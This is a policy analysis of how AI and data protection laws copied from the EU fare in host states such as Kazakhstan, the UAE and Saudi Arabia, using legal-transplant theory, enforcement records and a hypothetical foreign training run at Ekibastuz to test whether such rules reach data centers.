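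Legrand's best example involves two wealthy neighbors, England and France. In *O'Reilly v Mackman* (1982), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, required people with a public law complaint against an authority to use a special procedure instead of an ordinary lawsuit. The decision relied on a distinction between public and private law that had long mattered in France. The distinction had a purpose there because French law had a separate idea of the state's administration and needed judges who were independent but also understood administrative work. England had no such background, and its lawyers began a long argument about which cases were public.

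Britain's race relations law took the phrase "national origins" from the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Kahn-Freund observed that the phrase could mean something very different in a country without America's long history of immigration.

Legrand's conclusion goes too far, however. Teubner objects that it cannot explain the many quick and smooth borrowings among Western countries, and he finds Legrand's empirical support thin. Interpretation also varies within a single country, yet people still speak of one law there. The defensible version of Legrand's claim is that identical wording does not guarantee identical decisions. For example, two countries may both require "human oversight" of software that decides loan applications. Officials in one may insist on an employee who can overrule the software and has time to do so, while officials in the other may accept a signature at the bottom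 of each day's list of decisions. Only decided cases or official guidance will show the difference.

### A foreign rule as an irritant

Gunther Teubner, a German legal sociologist, expected a borrowed rule and its new surroundings to change each other. In his account, local lawyers rebuild the rule in their own style, businesses and other groups react to the rebuilt rule for their own reasons, and their reactions push the law to change again. He thought the transplant metaphor was misleading because it suggests that the receiving system must either accept the rule or reject it.

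Teubner's example was the principle of good faith, which entered British consumer law in 1994 through an EU directive on unfair contract terms. British judges had recently called a duty to negotiate in good faith "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties". German courts had built many duties on the principle, requiring companies to inform each other, cooperate, and renegotiate long-term contracts if circumstances changed. These duties suited an economy with long-term bank finance, strong business associations and lasting relations between suppliers. British companies had shorter horizons, competed harder and gave managers more control. Teubner predicted that British business would meet German-style duties of cooperation with "cool indifference", but that British courts would disrupt business a great deal if they used good faith to forbid certain excesses. He concluded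 that the attempt to make European contract law uniform would create new differences.

Part of the forecast came true. In 2001 the House of Lords interpreted good faith in these consumer rules as "fair and open dealing", a practical standard without the German system of doctrines. But the wider upheaval it predicted in how British companies do business did not result.

Teubner's distinction between loose and tight coupling is more useful to an evaluator than the metaphor. A loosely coupled rule matters mainly to lawyers, who can absorb it with some adjustment. A tightly coupled rule is tied to how an industry, a hospital system or a technology works, so it meets resistance from outside the law. A company that rents chips for a training run responds to costs, deadlines and the supply of power. A duty to keep a file that nobody reads affects none of these, but a rule that lets a ministry delay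 the run affects all three.

Almost any outcome fits the theory. Rejection, distortion and indifference all count as confirmation unless someone says beforehand which one to expect. Atar, in *The Impossibility of a Grand Transplant Theory*, sensibly concludes from Turkey's adoption of European civil law in the 1920s that each borrowing should be judged separately. The parts of a single borrowed law may need separate judgment too. Kahn-Freund cites fieldwork that found rural communities in Turkey had rejected the family law in the Swiss code, though the code as a whole remained in force. An evaluator should expect similarly uneven results from a long AI statute, and judge its bans, labels and reporting duties one at a time.

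### What a comparison of 49 countries found

All four theorists argued mainly from chosen examples. *Why Legal Transplants?* reviews the field, criticizes its "anemic" treatment of power and calls for empirical methods. The best-known attempt at measurement is *Economic development, legality, and the transplant effect* (2003), by Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard, two economists and a lawyer.

Their sample contains 49 countries, some of which developed their own legal systems and most of which borrowed them. They measure what they call legality, meaning how well legal institutions work in practice, by combining five ratings: the efficiency of the courts, the rule of law, freedom from corruption, low risk that the government will seize property, and low risk that it will break its contracts. They set the weights with a statistical method called principal component analysis, so that the index captures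 as much as possible of the variation the ratings share.

The study then divides the borrowers by how they received foreign law. A country counts as receptive if it adapted the law to local conditions, or if its people already knew the basic principles, as English settlers in Australia did. All other borrowers count as unreceptive. Japan is an example of adaptation. According to Kahn-Freund, it took German contract and property law before the First World War but adopted the family law only with modifications.

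Receptive borrowers and countries that developed their own law had more effective legal institutions than unreceptive borrowers. How the law arrived mattered more than whether it came from the English, French, German or Scandinavian family, and the effect of legal family varied with the measure of legality. Reception also had a strong indirect effect on income, because it influenced how well the law worked, which in turn affected development.

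Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard explain the pattern by demand for the law. When a law makes sense to people, they use it, which gives judges and lawyers a reason to become good at applying it and creates pressure for courts and agencies that work. Where people see no use for the law, the institutions that support it stay weak.

There are good reasons to doubt that reception caused all of the difference. A capable state is better at both adapting foreign law and running courts, so capability could explain both. Settlers who knew English law also brought schools, capital and political habits. The ratings come largely from firms that assessed country risk for investors, and an analyst may rate a rich country's courts too favorably because the country is rich. The researchers also had to judge which countries were receptive. With only 49 cases, these influences are hard to separate. The study covers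 whole legal systems over more than a century, so it cannot provide an estimate for a single statute in its first year.

The argument about demand applies here better than the numbers do. Residents have a reason to use rules on software for lending or hiring, but not rules on models trained locally for customers elsewhere. Demand for rules on that training would have to come from the government or from abroad.

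### Institutions that copy the look of working ones

In *Looking Like a State*, the development researchers Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2013) call a reform that stops at appearances "isomorphic mimicry." "Isomorphic" means having the same shape, and sociologists had already used the word for organizations that grow alike because they imitate each other. "Mimicry" comes from biology. Predators avoid the harmless scarlet kingsnake because its colored bands resemble those of the venomous coral snake, so the kingsnake gains protection without producing venom.

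A government agency can gain in a similar way. Donors, rating bodies and foreign partners can see whether an agency has a modern law, a strategy and an organization chart more easily than whether it does its job, so they give it money and respect for adopting the right forms. This weakens the pressure to improve its work, and an official who proposes something unfamiliar that might work better takes a risk for no reward. The pattern can continue for decades without anyone intending to deceive. Uganda is a common example in this literature. The nonprofit Global Integrity gave Uganda's anti-corruption laws nearly full marks but found a very wide gap between those laws and practice.

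Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews add a second mechanism, premature load bearing. A new agency given all the duties of an experienced one may fail at all of them, even though it might have managed a few. Bangladesh's seven proposed AI bodies would run this risk if they took on their duties before they had the staff.

Critics can misuse the theory of borrowed law by calling every young institution a fake. Regulators that now function also began with a statute and an empty office. A law's first year is rarely enough to judge an institution, because it takes time to see whether staff, inspections and decisions follow.

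### When the real work is to reassure investors

A copied law can be useful to a government even if no one enforces it. Suppose a company considering a data center sees a 10 percent chance that the host government will later improvise an AI rule that costs the company $200 million. If a familiar, EU-style statute cuts that chance to 5 percent, the statute is worth $10 million to the company (0.05 × $200 million) on the day it passes. The company may never deal with the regulator, and active enforcement could reduce the benefit.

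Costa dos Anjos argues in *The “Brussels Effect” and beyond* that clear rules reduce uncertainty and help start-ups attract investment, but warns that a direct transplant of the AI Act may not suit every jurisdiction. Even a statute that fits local needs badly may show a foreign company roughly what the government intends, in terms its lawyers know.

However, the signal is weak. A government that does not intend to keep its word can pass a statute about as easily as one that does, and the next parliament can amend it. Large investors can ask for something stronger, such as a contract that sends disputes to arbitrators abroad. Research on ordinary businesses suggests that written law is often a poor guide to what they experience. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2015), in *How Business Is Done in the Developing World*, found that the time licenses and permits should legally take poorly predicted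 the time company managers reported. They concluded that strict rules and weak enforcement create room for "deals" that differ between companies. A multibillion-dollar data center is an obvious candidate for such a deal.

Unlike mimicry, this use of law does not have to fool its audience. Mimicry depends on onlookers who see the rules and institutions and assume they work, but an investor may know that the regulator has no inspectors and be content with that. Better information would therefore embarrass a government that practices mimicry but have little effect on one whose real audience is investors.

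### Predictions to check in a host state

The table turns each theory into an expectation about copied AI rules. The last column gives the observation that would count against it.

| Theory | What to expect in a host state | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Watson: rules move easily | Legislatures copy the EU's text closely, whatever their industry or politics | They rewrite or drop provisions in ways that follow local interests |
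| Kahn-Freund: political power decides | Rules on AI sold to residents take hold, while independent supervision of the state and its partners does not | A regulator sanctions a data center company that the state partly owns |
| Legrand: only words travel | Officials apply the same wording differently from their EU counterparts | On matching facts, local and EU decisions regularly agree |
| Teubner: foreign rules irritate | Companies ignore paperwork duties but reorganize around rules that can stop a project, with side effects that nobody planned | Companies treat both kinds of rule alike, or the rules work just as they do in the EU |
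| Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard: reception matters | A state that adapted the rules, or already knew them, enforces more than an equally rich state that copied word for word | The word-for-word copier enforces as much or more |
| Isomorphic mimicry | Councils, strategies and risk lists appear quickly, but inspectors and decisions do not follow | Staff and inspections keep growing after outside attention has moved on |
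| Signal to investors | Officials advertise the law abroad and keep its burden on data center companies light | Investors ignore the law, or the state enforces it at a major investor's expense |

Some of these checks are already possible. Kazakhstan's looser exceptions for facial recognition and Vietnam's wide discretion for officials both suit the governments that made these changes, which counts against a strong reading of Watson. For the other checks, data protection laws provide a longer record, because many countries copied them years earlier.

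Testing Legrand's prediction requires decided cases on both sides. The EU's high-risk duties do not apply yet, so for now only the bans and labeling rules allow a comparison. The prediction about reception should be tested in countries of similar wealth. If the UAE enforced its rules more than Vietnam did, the cause could be the UAE's greater wealth.

Several rows also lead to the same visible result, a law that no one has enforced against a foreign data center. To tell them apart, an evaluator can look at how the regulator operates. If it fines local lenders but never asks the state's own data center partner for a document, Kahn-Freund's explanation fits best. If it has published a full set of procedures but has no inspectors, that suggests mimicry. If it has inspectors but the government has promised foreign tenants that they will stay away, the law is probably meant for investors.

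## Use data protection laws as the precedent

Governments, including some that host foreign data centers, have been copying European data protection law for decades, so their experience is the best available evidence of what happens when a country borrows a technology rule. A data protection law governs what organizations may do with information about identifiable people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced a 1995 directive and took effect in 2018, requires organizations to have a legal ground for every use of personal data. It gives people the right to see, correct and sometimes delete the data organizations hold about them. An independent authority in each member state enforces it.

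The AI Act and the GDPR come from the same lawmakers, bind some companies outside Europe, make companies assess and document risks, and depend heavily on national authorities that can impose large fines. In the Gulf, AI and data protection also share regulators. Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority issued the country's AI ethics principles and enforces its data protection law, and the UAE put both subjects under one federal authority in June 2026. However, the GDPR had some advantages abroad that the AI Act lacks, so using it as a precedent may make copied AI rules look more promising than they are.

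### How far the European model has spread

In *172 countries with data privacy laws* (2025), the Australian legal scholar Graham Greenleaf counted 172 countries with such a law by March 2025. Sweden passed the first national law in 1973. Since then, an average of 3.3 countries a year have passed one, rising to 5.4 a year since 2020. Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey counted 144 for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, in *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*. The two lists probably differ over what counts as a privacy law. Timing may also matter, because a law can take effect years after a legislature passes it.

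Neither figure shows how many countries copied the EU. Greenleaf had addressed that question in a 2012 paper, excerpted by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2012). He compared two European texts, the 1995 directive and Convention 108 (a Council of Europe data protection treaty that countries outside Europe can join), with the OECD's guidelines and a framework from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. If a country's law contains a rule that appears in all four texts, the rule could have come from any of them, but a rule that appears only in the European texts is a sign of European influence. For example, the directive required an independent supervisory authority, and the OECD guidelines did not.

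Greenleaf then looked for these distinctively European rules in 33 of the 39 national laws that existed outside Europe, and found much more European influence than people had realized. *The European model*, from France's data protection authority, CNIL, credits him with finding that 32 of the 39 were very similar to the directive. Greenleaf warned that for most of these laws the resemblance was "on paper".

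By 2023, Greenleaf had counted up to 67 countries outside Europe whose laws showed significant GDPR influence, according to *The GDPR resonates globally, perhaps even more outside Europe than in it* (Swift, 2023). He told Swift that the parts countries copy vary a great deal. Kazakhstan and Vietnam also copied the AI Act selectively, so selective copying is normal and does not by itself predict that a law will fail.

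### Where copied laws stall

After the legislature passes a data protection law, the government must issue regulations that fill in the details, create an authority and staff it, and the authority must then decide cases. Countries get stuck at each of these stages.

Egypt passed its data protection law in 2020, but its minister of communications did not issue the regulations until 1 November 2025, as Al Tamimi & Company's *From Policy to Practice* reports. Companies need a license to collect, store or process personal data. In *As the Compliance Deadline Nears* (2026), Masaar, an Egyptian group that works on technology and law, compares the statute, the regulations and the data protection center's guidelines, and finds differences that leave the 90-day limit for deciding license applications uncertain. A company could therefore apply on time and still not know when it would have its license.

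India passed its data protection act in 2023, and the rules that bring it into force came about two years later. IAPP's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* mentions these rules and reports that Ecuador and Indonesia have only recently introduced agencies to interpret and enforce their 2021 and 2022 laws, respectively.

The best figures on the data protection authorities that do exist come from the Global Privacy Assembly, their worldwide association, which surveys its members every three years. In its *2023 GPA Census* (2024), 78 of 137 members reported figures for 2022. Their staffs ranged from two people to more than a thousand, and a few very large authorities raised the average to 124. Of the respondents, 42 percent had fewer than 50 employees, and almost a third had a budget under $1 million.

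Legal powers were far more common than adequate resources. Of the authorities surveyed, 94 percent could compel organizations to provide information and 84 percent could search their premises. But when the authorities were grouped by caseload, the largest group, with 23 authorities, had accepted fewer than 50 cases for investigation in the year. Fifty-nine authorities published decisions, and most of those published fewer than 50. The 78 authorities publicly named 615 organizations for breaking the law, an average of about eight each.

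These figures probably overstate how well the typical copied law works, because most respondents were European and a country that never created an authority could not reply. In 2023, Greenleaf found that 36 United Nations members had no data privacy law, which leaves 157 that did. If no authority outside the sample published decisions, the share of these countries that publish decisions would be roughly 59 out of 157, or 38 percent. The true minimum is a little lower because some countries have more than one member authority. The actual share is probably between this minimum and the sample's 76 percent, so a copied privacy law has a fair chance of leading to published decisions but is far from certain to.

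Money explains part of the variation. Authorities' budgets and staff tend to grow with a country's population and economic output, and in 2017 they were smallest in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East. But wealth alone would not predict the difference between Saudi Arabia and the UAE, the Gulf's two richest data center hosts. They issued their laws within days of each other in September 2021, and their records have since diverged sharply.

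### The UAE's law and its missing regulations

The UAE's Federal Decree-Law No. 45 of 2021 took effect on 2 January 2022, but the regulations it depends on had still not appeared in September 2026. According to Eduverse's *UAE — Personal Data Protection Law (Federal Decree-Law 45/2021)*, a reference page for education technology companies, Article 28 required the regulations within six months of the law's issue, by March 2022. Article 29 gives companies six months from the date of the regulations to comply, and the government can extend that period once. Eduverse searched the official legislation portal in Arabic on 20 September 2026 and found no regulations. The law firm Morgan Lewis had reported the same three months earlier in *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026).

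The duties therefore already apply on paper, but the compliance period has not started. If the government issued the regulations on 1 January 2027, companies would have until 1 July to comply. A six-month extension would move the deadline to January 2028, six years after the law took effect.

Several duties also lack the details needed to enforce them. A company must report a data breach, but the law leaves the deadline to the regulations. The law also sets no fines, because Article 26 leaves the list of violations and the penalties to a later cabinet resolution. The GDPR, by contrast, requires companies to notify the regulator within 72 hours of discovering most breaches and sets the maximum fines itself.

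The regulator has had a similar history. A companion decree (UAE government, 2021) made the Emirates Data Office a separate legal entity with financial and administrative independence. Chambers, a publisher of legal guides, reports in *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026) that the office can investigate complaints, audit companies, issue compliance notices and impose significant fines. Morgan Lewis reports that the office never became fully operational. On 14 June 2026 the government announced that a new Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data would absorb it.

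Morgan Lewis expects the new authority to finish the regulations and thinks the conditions for progress are in place for the first time. But the firm also sees a risk that AI policy and digital government will crowd out data protection in the authority's early phase. The authority also has to set national AI policy, expand research and build partnerships abroad, and privacy enforcement will compete with these for attention.

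The UAE is too rich for a shortage of money to explain its five-year delay in writing regulations. The delay fits isomorphic mimicry, in which a country adopts the visible parts of an institution without the working parts. It fits about as well with the idea that the law was a signal to investors, since the law gave foreign companies familiar concepts and cost them little.

### Saudi Arabia's 48 decisions

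Saudi Arabia amended its Personal Data Protection Law in 2023 before bringing it into force on 14 September that year, and gave organizations a year to comply. The law has been fully enforceable since 14 September 2024, according to Clyde & Co's *Enforcement of the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law is live* (2026). The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) supervises the law, and committees with legal and technical members decide on violations.

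In January 2026, SDAIA announced that the committees had issued 48 decisions over the previous year, each confirming a violation and imposing a penalty. The newspaper Okaz listed the violations: unlawful collection and processing, disclosure without a legal ground, inadequate security measures, and marketing messages sent without consent. In *Saudi Arabia's data protection authority steps up enforcement*, Alsubaie calls these the first substantive wave of rulings under the law.

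The procedure is also strict. Clyde & Co says that a company has five days to respond once SDAIA notifies it of an alleged violation, and that the committees can demand confidential records from any person or entity. They can fine a company up to 5 million riyals (about $1.3 million), and double that for a repeat violation. The company then has 60 days to appeal to a court. Compared with the figures in the Global Privacy Assembly's census, 48 decisions is a respectable number for an authority in its first full year.

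The announcement omits the details an evaluator of data center rules would most want, the companies' names and the fine amounts, even though the committees can order a company to publish its penalty. All 48 decisions could concern shops and clinics, or some could concern a state-owned company or a foreign cloud provider. Kahn-Freund's theory predicts that regulators will enforce the rules against ordinary businesses but not against the state's partners. A breakdown of the decisions by ownership and sector would show whether this is happening. Until SDAIA publishes one, the Saudi record is good evidence that a Gulf regulator will enforce a borrowed rule against somebody, but not evidence of how it would treat the operator of a large AI campus.

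### Kazakhstan's older law and its few court cases

Kazakhstan adopted its personal data law in 2013, five years before the GDPR took effect, so the law has the longest record of the three. It also matches the GDPR less closely than the other two do. The GDPR distinguishes the controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, who handles it on the controller's behalf. Kazakh law assigns duties to the "owner" and "operator" of a database, and Khamidullina, the AEQUITAS partner, says these do not match the duties of the controller and processor.

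When she reviewed Kazakh court practice in early 2024, after the law's first decade, she found very few judgments on personal data. Most of the published cases were mainly about honor, dignity or business reputation, with a data complaint added. The shortage of cases probably reflects how rarely people whose data leaked went to court, rather than companies obeying the law, since she also describes many violations that the Kazakh media had discussed extensively in the preceding years. However, court judgments would not include fines or orders from officials that nobody appealed.

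Few judgments also mean few authoritative answers to questions of interpretation. A 2026 article published by Chambers finds gaps and inconsistencies between the AI law, the amended data law and Kazakhstan's new Digital Code. One concerns online stores that recommend products. The AI law's lowest category of autonomy covers systems where a human always makes the final choice, and a store might put its software there because the shopper decides whether to buy. The article calls this a legal error. It argues that the human must be someone working for the system's owner, and that the system acts autonomously because nobody at the store approves each recommendation before a shopper sees it. The argument is reasonable, but it wouldn't bind anyone unless a court accepted it.

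### What the special legal zones add

The UAE and Kazakhstan have special legal zones with their own data protection laws. The UAE's Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM) are financial free zones, and the federal law exempts companies in free zones that have their own data protection laws. Kazakhstan's Astana International Financial Centre (AIFC) is a similar zone, with its own court and commercial rules based on English law. The table compares each zone's law with the national one and also covers Saudi Arabia.

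| Law | Regulator | Enforcement record |
|---|---|---|
| UAE federal law, 2021 | Emirates Data Office, absorbed into the new authority in 2026 | None, and no regulations by September 2026 |
| DIFC law, 2020 | Commissioner of Data Protection | Decisions and sanctions |
| ADGM regulations, 2021 | Office of Data Protection | Decisions and sanctions |
| Kazakh national law, 2013 | Digital ministry | Very few court judgments by early 2024 |
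| AIFC regulations | Data protection commissioner | No data protection case among 98 court cases from 2019 to 2023 |
| Saudi law, 2021 | SDAIA and its committees | 48 decisions in 2025 |

The two UAE zones are the most useful comparison because they share a government and a national economy with the mainland. Morgan Lewis describes the zones' regulators as having active and increasingly sophisticated enforcement practices, including guidance on how they interpret their rules. The DIFC also keeps revising its rules, and in June 2026 it opened a 30-day consultation on changes to its AI and data protection rules, according to Dayanand's *DIFC gives firms 30 days to respond to new AI data rules*. The zones show that the UAE can staff a European-style regulator when it wants one.

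Demand for data protection is a plausible reason for the difference. Banks and law firms in the zones have European clients, know the legal concepts, and have reason to want a credible regulator. Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard proposed the same mechanism for whole legal systems. The zones are also small and their companies chose to register there, so a regulator has fewer and better-advised firms to supervise than it would on the mainland.

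Astana's zone shows that the structure alone isn't enough. Khamidullina calls its regulations a "simplified" version of the GDPR. They include the European principles, provide for a commissioner, and list 32 mostly European jurisdictions to which companies may freely send data. But the highest fine is $25,000, and she found no data protection case in the zone's court, although 2,537 companies had registered in the zone by February 2024. The drafters also left out the right to object to automated decisions, the GDPR provision closest to AI.

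An evaluator should not treat a financial zone's enforcement record as the whole country's. A data center on ordinary UAE land falls under the federal law, whose regulator has taken no visible action, even if the regulators in the two financial zones are active.

### The reward that data protection offered

European data protection law gave other countries an incentive to copy it that the AI Act does not. The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to other countries unless those countries protect it adequately. *GDPR as Global Data Protection Regulation* describes this standard as "essentially equivalent" protection. When the European Commission issues an adequacy decision, data can flow to that country almost as if it were in the EU. Without one, companies need other safeguards. For example, a Kazakh firm that analyzes medical records for European hospitals would usually have to sign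 standard contract clauses with each hospital, and each hospital would have to consider whether Kazakh law undermines them.

The condition covers enforcement as well as the text of the law. The GDPR requires the Commission to consider whether the country has an independent authority that functions effectively, and to review its decisions at least every four years. A country that passes a statute but never sets up an effective authority should therefore not get the reward, and one whose authority later becomes ineffective could lose it.

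There is evidence that the reward worked on some governments. Greenleaf told Swift that South Korea and other Asian countries had updated or passed laws to obtain adequacy, and that Canada was considering changes partly to keep its adequacy status. *Global Data Privacy* (Schwartz, 2019) uses Japan and the United States as cases to describe how the EU negotiated with other countries rather than simply imposing its law through market power. According to ITIF, the EU encouraged countries seeking access to its market to join Convention 108 as a first step toward GDPR-style rules.

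But adequacy can't explain most of the spread. At the start of 2026 the Commission's list had fewer than twenty entries, and none of the three host states was on it. Domestic politics often mattered more. Rafael Zanatta, who directs the think tank Data Privacy Brasil, told Swift that Brazil's 2018 law passed because of the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, an approaching election, and the World Cup. Brazil lost to Belgium in the quarterfinals, and Zanatta believes that a Brazilian title would have brought a national holiday and prevented the vote on the bill. Saudi Arabia enforces its law without an adequacy decision, so the reward helps but isn't necessary for enforcement.

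The nearest equivalent in the AI Act is a provision that lets the EU authorize foreign testing bodies to carry out conformity assessments. It applies only where the EU has an agreement with the country, and it saves exporters some trouble without giving the country's law any special status. Kazakhstan dropped the conformity assessment from its law, so it has no obvious use for the provision. American export licenses for chips matter far more to a country that wants to host data centers, but their conditions concern where the chips go and who uses them, so copying the AI Act does little to help it get one.

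### Who would complain

Much of a data protection authority's work comes from individual complaints. People notice spam, a leaked phone number or a clinic that shares their records, and they can report these problems without knowing anything about computer systems. The Saudi decisions on marketing messages deal with problems of this kind. The law firm CMS observed in *One year anniversary* that SDAIA responded "promptly and forcefully" to complaints from the people whose data was at issue.

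Copied AI rules share some of this advantage where they protect residents. A person who sees a fake video of themselves will know it is fake without being told. A loan applicant knows about the refusal but may not know that software made it, so a right to complain is of little use unless the law requires disclosure of AI use. Kazakhstan's requirement that businesses disclose AI-provided services could therefore do more for enforcement than its bans. Even in a country without an AI law, data protection authorities can already take many of these cases, because scoring programs and face databases use personal data.

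Almost nobody is in a position to complain when a developer breaks a rule on training models. The Kazakh copyright rule is an exception, because an author who has prohibited training on a book might find a model that recites it, and the author would have a financial reason to sue. Even the best-performing data protection regulators offer little guidance on dangerous development, because much of their work starts when somebody who knows that something has happened reports it. For dangerous development, regulators need a different way to start a case, such as a duty on developers to notify the authority before a large training run.

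### Late enforcement and what it costs

It may be too early to judge copied AI laws, because enforcement often begins years after a law is passed. Saudi Arabia's data protection law looks like a success in 2026, but in 2022 the government had issued it and not yet applied it, much like the UAE's. The first substantial set of decisions came about four years after the law. If Kazakhstan's AI law followed the same timetable, its first decisions would appear around 2029, so finding none by December 2026 would be weak evidence of failure. The EU itself will not apply most of its high-risk AI duties until more than three years after the AI Act came into force.

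Delay can improve a law. Saudi lawmakers used the delay to amend theirs. Greenleaf (2025) concludes in *Global data privacy laws 2025* that revisions to existing laws now matter more than new laws in countries that had none.

But the other cases show that waiting does not guarantee enforcement. Kazakhstan's data law produced very few judgments in more than ten years. Comparing the Saudi and UAE laws suggests checking whether a law's duties start on a fixed date, which is more specific than checking its age. Saudi companies had a fixed date by which to comply and a regulator already in operation. In the UAE, the compliance period starts only when the government issues regulations, which it has not done, so each month of delay also postpones the companies' deadline. A copied AI law deserves more patience if its duties start on a fixed date. By this measure, Vietnam's and Kazakhstan's AI laws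 start better than the UAE's privacy law did. Vietnam's list of high-risk systems was in effect about eight months after the National Assembly passed the law, and Kazakhstan's labeling duties already apply. However, Kazakhstan has left its rules for the most autonomous systems to future laws, which could stall in the same way.

A four-year delay is also more harmful for some AI rules than for others. A regulator that starts checking loan software in 2029 can still protect everyone who applies for a loan after that. But in the meantime, a developer in a local data center could finish dozens of month-long training runs and copy every resulting model abroad, where the host state could not recall them.

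## Work out whether the rule reaches the data center

Waiting for a regulator makes sense only if the rule will one day apply to the companies in the data center. An evaluator can check this from the legal texts before the regulator has opened any cases. The answer depends on who has the duty, which activity triggers it, where that activity must happen, and which exemptions apply.

Checking who a statute covers before where it applies saves work. If a statute puts all its duties on companies that sell AI, it doesn't cover a company that only trains a model, and the wording on territory no longer matters.

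Laws assign duties to roles, and one company can hold several. These roles include providers and deployers in the EU's AI Act, frontier developers in California's SB 53, and owners, holders and users in Kazakhstan's law. Renting out chips does not by itself put a data center operator into any of them. A law may apply when a company trains a model, sells it, uses it or distributes its output, and its reach may depend on where the chips are, where the company is registered or where its customers live. A host state often has little connection to a foreign tenant beyond the chips on its territory, so a rule usually has to cover training or the renting of chips to reach that tenant.

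Exemptions can exclude a data center that the rule would otherwise cover. Some are in the AI statute, such as the EU's exclusions for research and defense. Others are in treaties or laws on investment zones, and the AI statute may not mention them.

### Who carries a duty when a foreign company trains at Ekibastuz

A foreign developer could train a model at Data Center Valley, a campus under construction at Ekibastuz in northeastern Kazakhstan. The case is hypothetical because the first building is due to open in the second quarter of 2027, as *Kazakhstan's Data Center Valley Targets 1 GW Capacity by 2029* (Kemelova, 2026) reports. In this case, the developer rents 100,000 chips there, trains a general-purpose language model, copies the finished file to its own country and deletes the local copy. It never offers the model in Kazakhstan. With current chips, the cluster would need roughly 200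 megawatts, more than any one building in the first phase could supply, so the developer would have to use two buildings or wait for the campus to grow.

The operator has almost no duties under the AI law. The statute defines an AI system as an information technology object that runs on one or more AI models, and a hall of chips without a customer's program does not fit that description. If the operator uses AI to control its cooling, it owns that system and must manage the system's risks, but this does not require it to look at the tenant's work. The law's only article on computing resources, Article 26, concerns access to the state's own AI platform.

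The tenant's position is less clear. It owns the model, but the law's main duties apply to owners of systems, who must manage the system's risks, protect it against unauthorized access, keep documentation and support users. A model still in training arguably becomes a system only when someone builds a product around it.

A Kazakh official could argue the opposite. The law requires owners to control a system and manage its risks over its whole life cycle, which would normally include the time before release. Developers also run unfinished models in test software many times during training, and a model inside test software looks much like a system. But most of the duties make sense only if a system has users, and in this case all the users are abroad. The ministry could settle the question, because Article 13 of the law lets it approve the criteria for what counts as an AI system. An evaluator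 should therefore read those criteria along with the statute.

Even under the reading least favorable to the tenant, the ministry would not learn much. The tenant would have to write a risk assessment and keep it up to date, but the law does not require it to send the assessment to anyone.

The lawyers Khamidullina and Greshnikov think the missing definition of a developer does not free developers from liability. Article 8 makes everyone involved in creating and operating an AI system responsible according to their role, so they expect courts to hold developers liable on general grounds. They would also make developers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, for defects in a system's design. People claiming damages now normally have to prove fault, which the two lawyers consider virtually impossible where harm comes from many layers of machine learning. Both kinds of liability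 also depend on an injured person bringing a claim, and if the exported model helps someone commit fraud in Canada, the victim has little reason to sue in Kazakhstan.

### Which rules the training run triggers

Some Kazakh rules apply to training itself, whether or not the tenant ever sells the model locally. The clearest is the copyright opt-out in Article 23. Article 27 also requires developers to train on data libraries (collections of data suitable for training) that the data's owners or holders provide for legitimate purposes set in advance. This article is unlikely to constrain a tenant that brings its own dataset much, because the tenant could say that it is the holder and that its purpose is to train a language model.

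Kazakhstan's restriction on scraping, which is outside its AI law, may be harder to satisfy. It covers more than faces. Khamidullina and Greshnikov describe a prohibition on building or expanding databases by untargeted extraction of personal data from public sources. Developers collect much of their training text from the web this way, and that text contains many names, addresses and life stories. If Kazakh officials treated a training dataset as a database, the prohibition would cover ordinary training data for language models. But a tenant that scraped the web elsewhere and only brought the dataset into Kazakhstan could argue that the extraction happened abroad.

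The seven bans in Article 17 cover both "the creation and operation" of systems with the listed capabilities on Kazakh territory, so a tenant that deliberately trained a system to manipulate people into harming themselves would probably break the law even if it exported the system the same day. The Kazakh law goes further here than the EU Act, which mostly does not regulate development until a product reaches the market. But a general-purpose model does not become a prohibited system just because someone could later use it for manipulation.

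An earlier draft of Kazakhstan's law, *Об искусственном интеллекте* ("On Artificial Intelligence"), included a ban that addressed the dangers of advanced AI much more directly, but the enacted version left it out. The draft prohibited the creation and release of fully autonomous systems, which it defined as systems that act regardless of preset parameters and that their owner cannot control. This ban would have applied to a developer training such a system at Ekibastuz for export.

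The same draft opened by limiting the law to AI relations arising on Kazakh territory. The lower house's September 2025 version, Mazhilis' *Об искусственном интеллекте* (2025), does not open with that clause, and the enacted law has no article on scope. This probably matters little for the Ekibastuz run, because a country's laws ordinarily apply to what companies do on its soil. It matters more for a foreign chatbot that Kazakhs use, because its provider may have no office or server in the country.

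The Kazakh law has no scope article, so it also has no exclusions for research or defense. The tenant cannot avoid the rules by calling its run an experiment, as it could under much of the EU Act. The table shows each party's legal position on ordinary Kazakh land.

| Rule | Operator | Tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright opt-out | No duty | Duty during training |
| Rules on data libraries | Duty only if it supplies data | Duty, but easy to meet |
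| Ban on untargeted scraping of personal data | Probably no duty | Possible duty, depending on where the scraping happened |
| Seven banned capabilities | No duty unless it helps create the system | Duty during training, if the system has such a capability |
| Risk management, security and documentation | No duty for the tenant's model | Arguable during training, none in practice after export |
| Labels and information for users | No duty | No duty, because no one in Kazakhstan receives the output |
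| Notice of a large run, tests for dangerous abilities, incident reports | No such rule | No such rule |

Article 8 also requires anyone creating an AI system to take energy efficiency and environmental harm into account. This duty is especially relevant to a training run that draws 200 megawatts in Ekibastuz, which lies on a large coal basin, but the article sets no numerical standard for the tenant to meet.

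### Whether a copied compute threshold would catch the run

Kazakhstan could fill the largest gap by copying a compute threshold and attaching duties to whoever trains above it. Whether the Ekibastuz run would cross the threshold depends on the number of chips, their speed, and utilization, the share of their top speed that they sustain in practice. Chips in a large cluster fall short of their top speed because they wait for data from one another and sometimes fail. Assume 5 × 10^15 operations per second per chip and 35 percent utilization. The cluster then performs

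100,000 × 5 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 1.75 × 10^20 operations per second.

It passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 16 hours and California's 10^26 after six and a half days.

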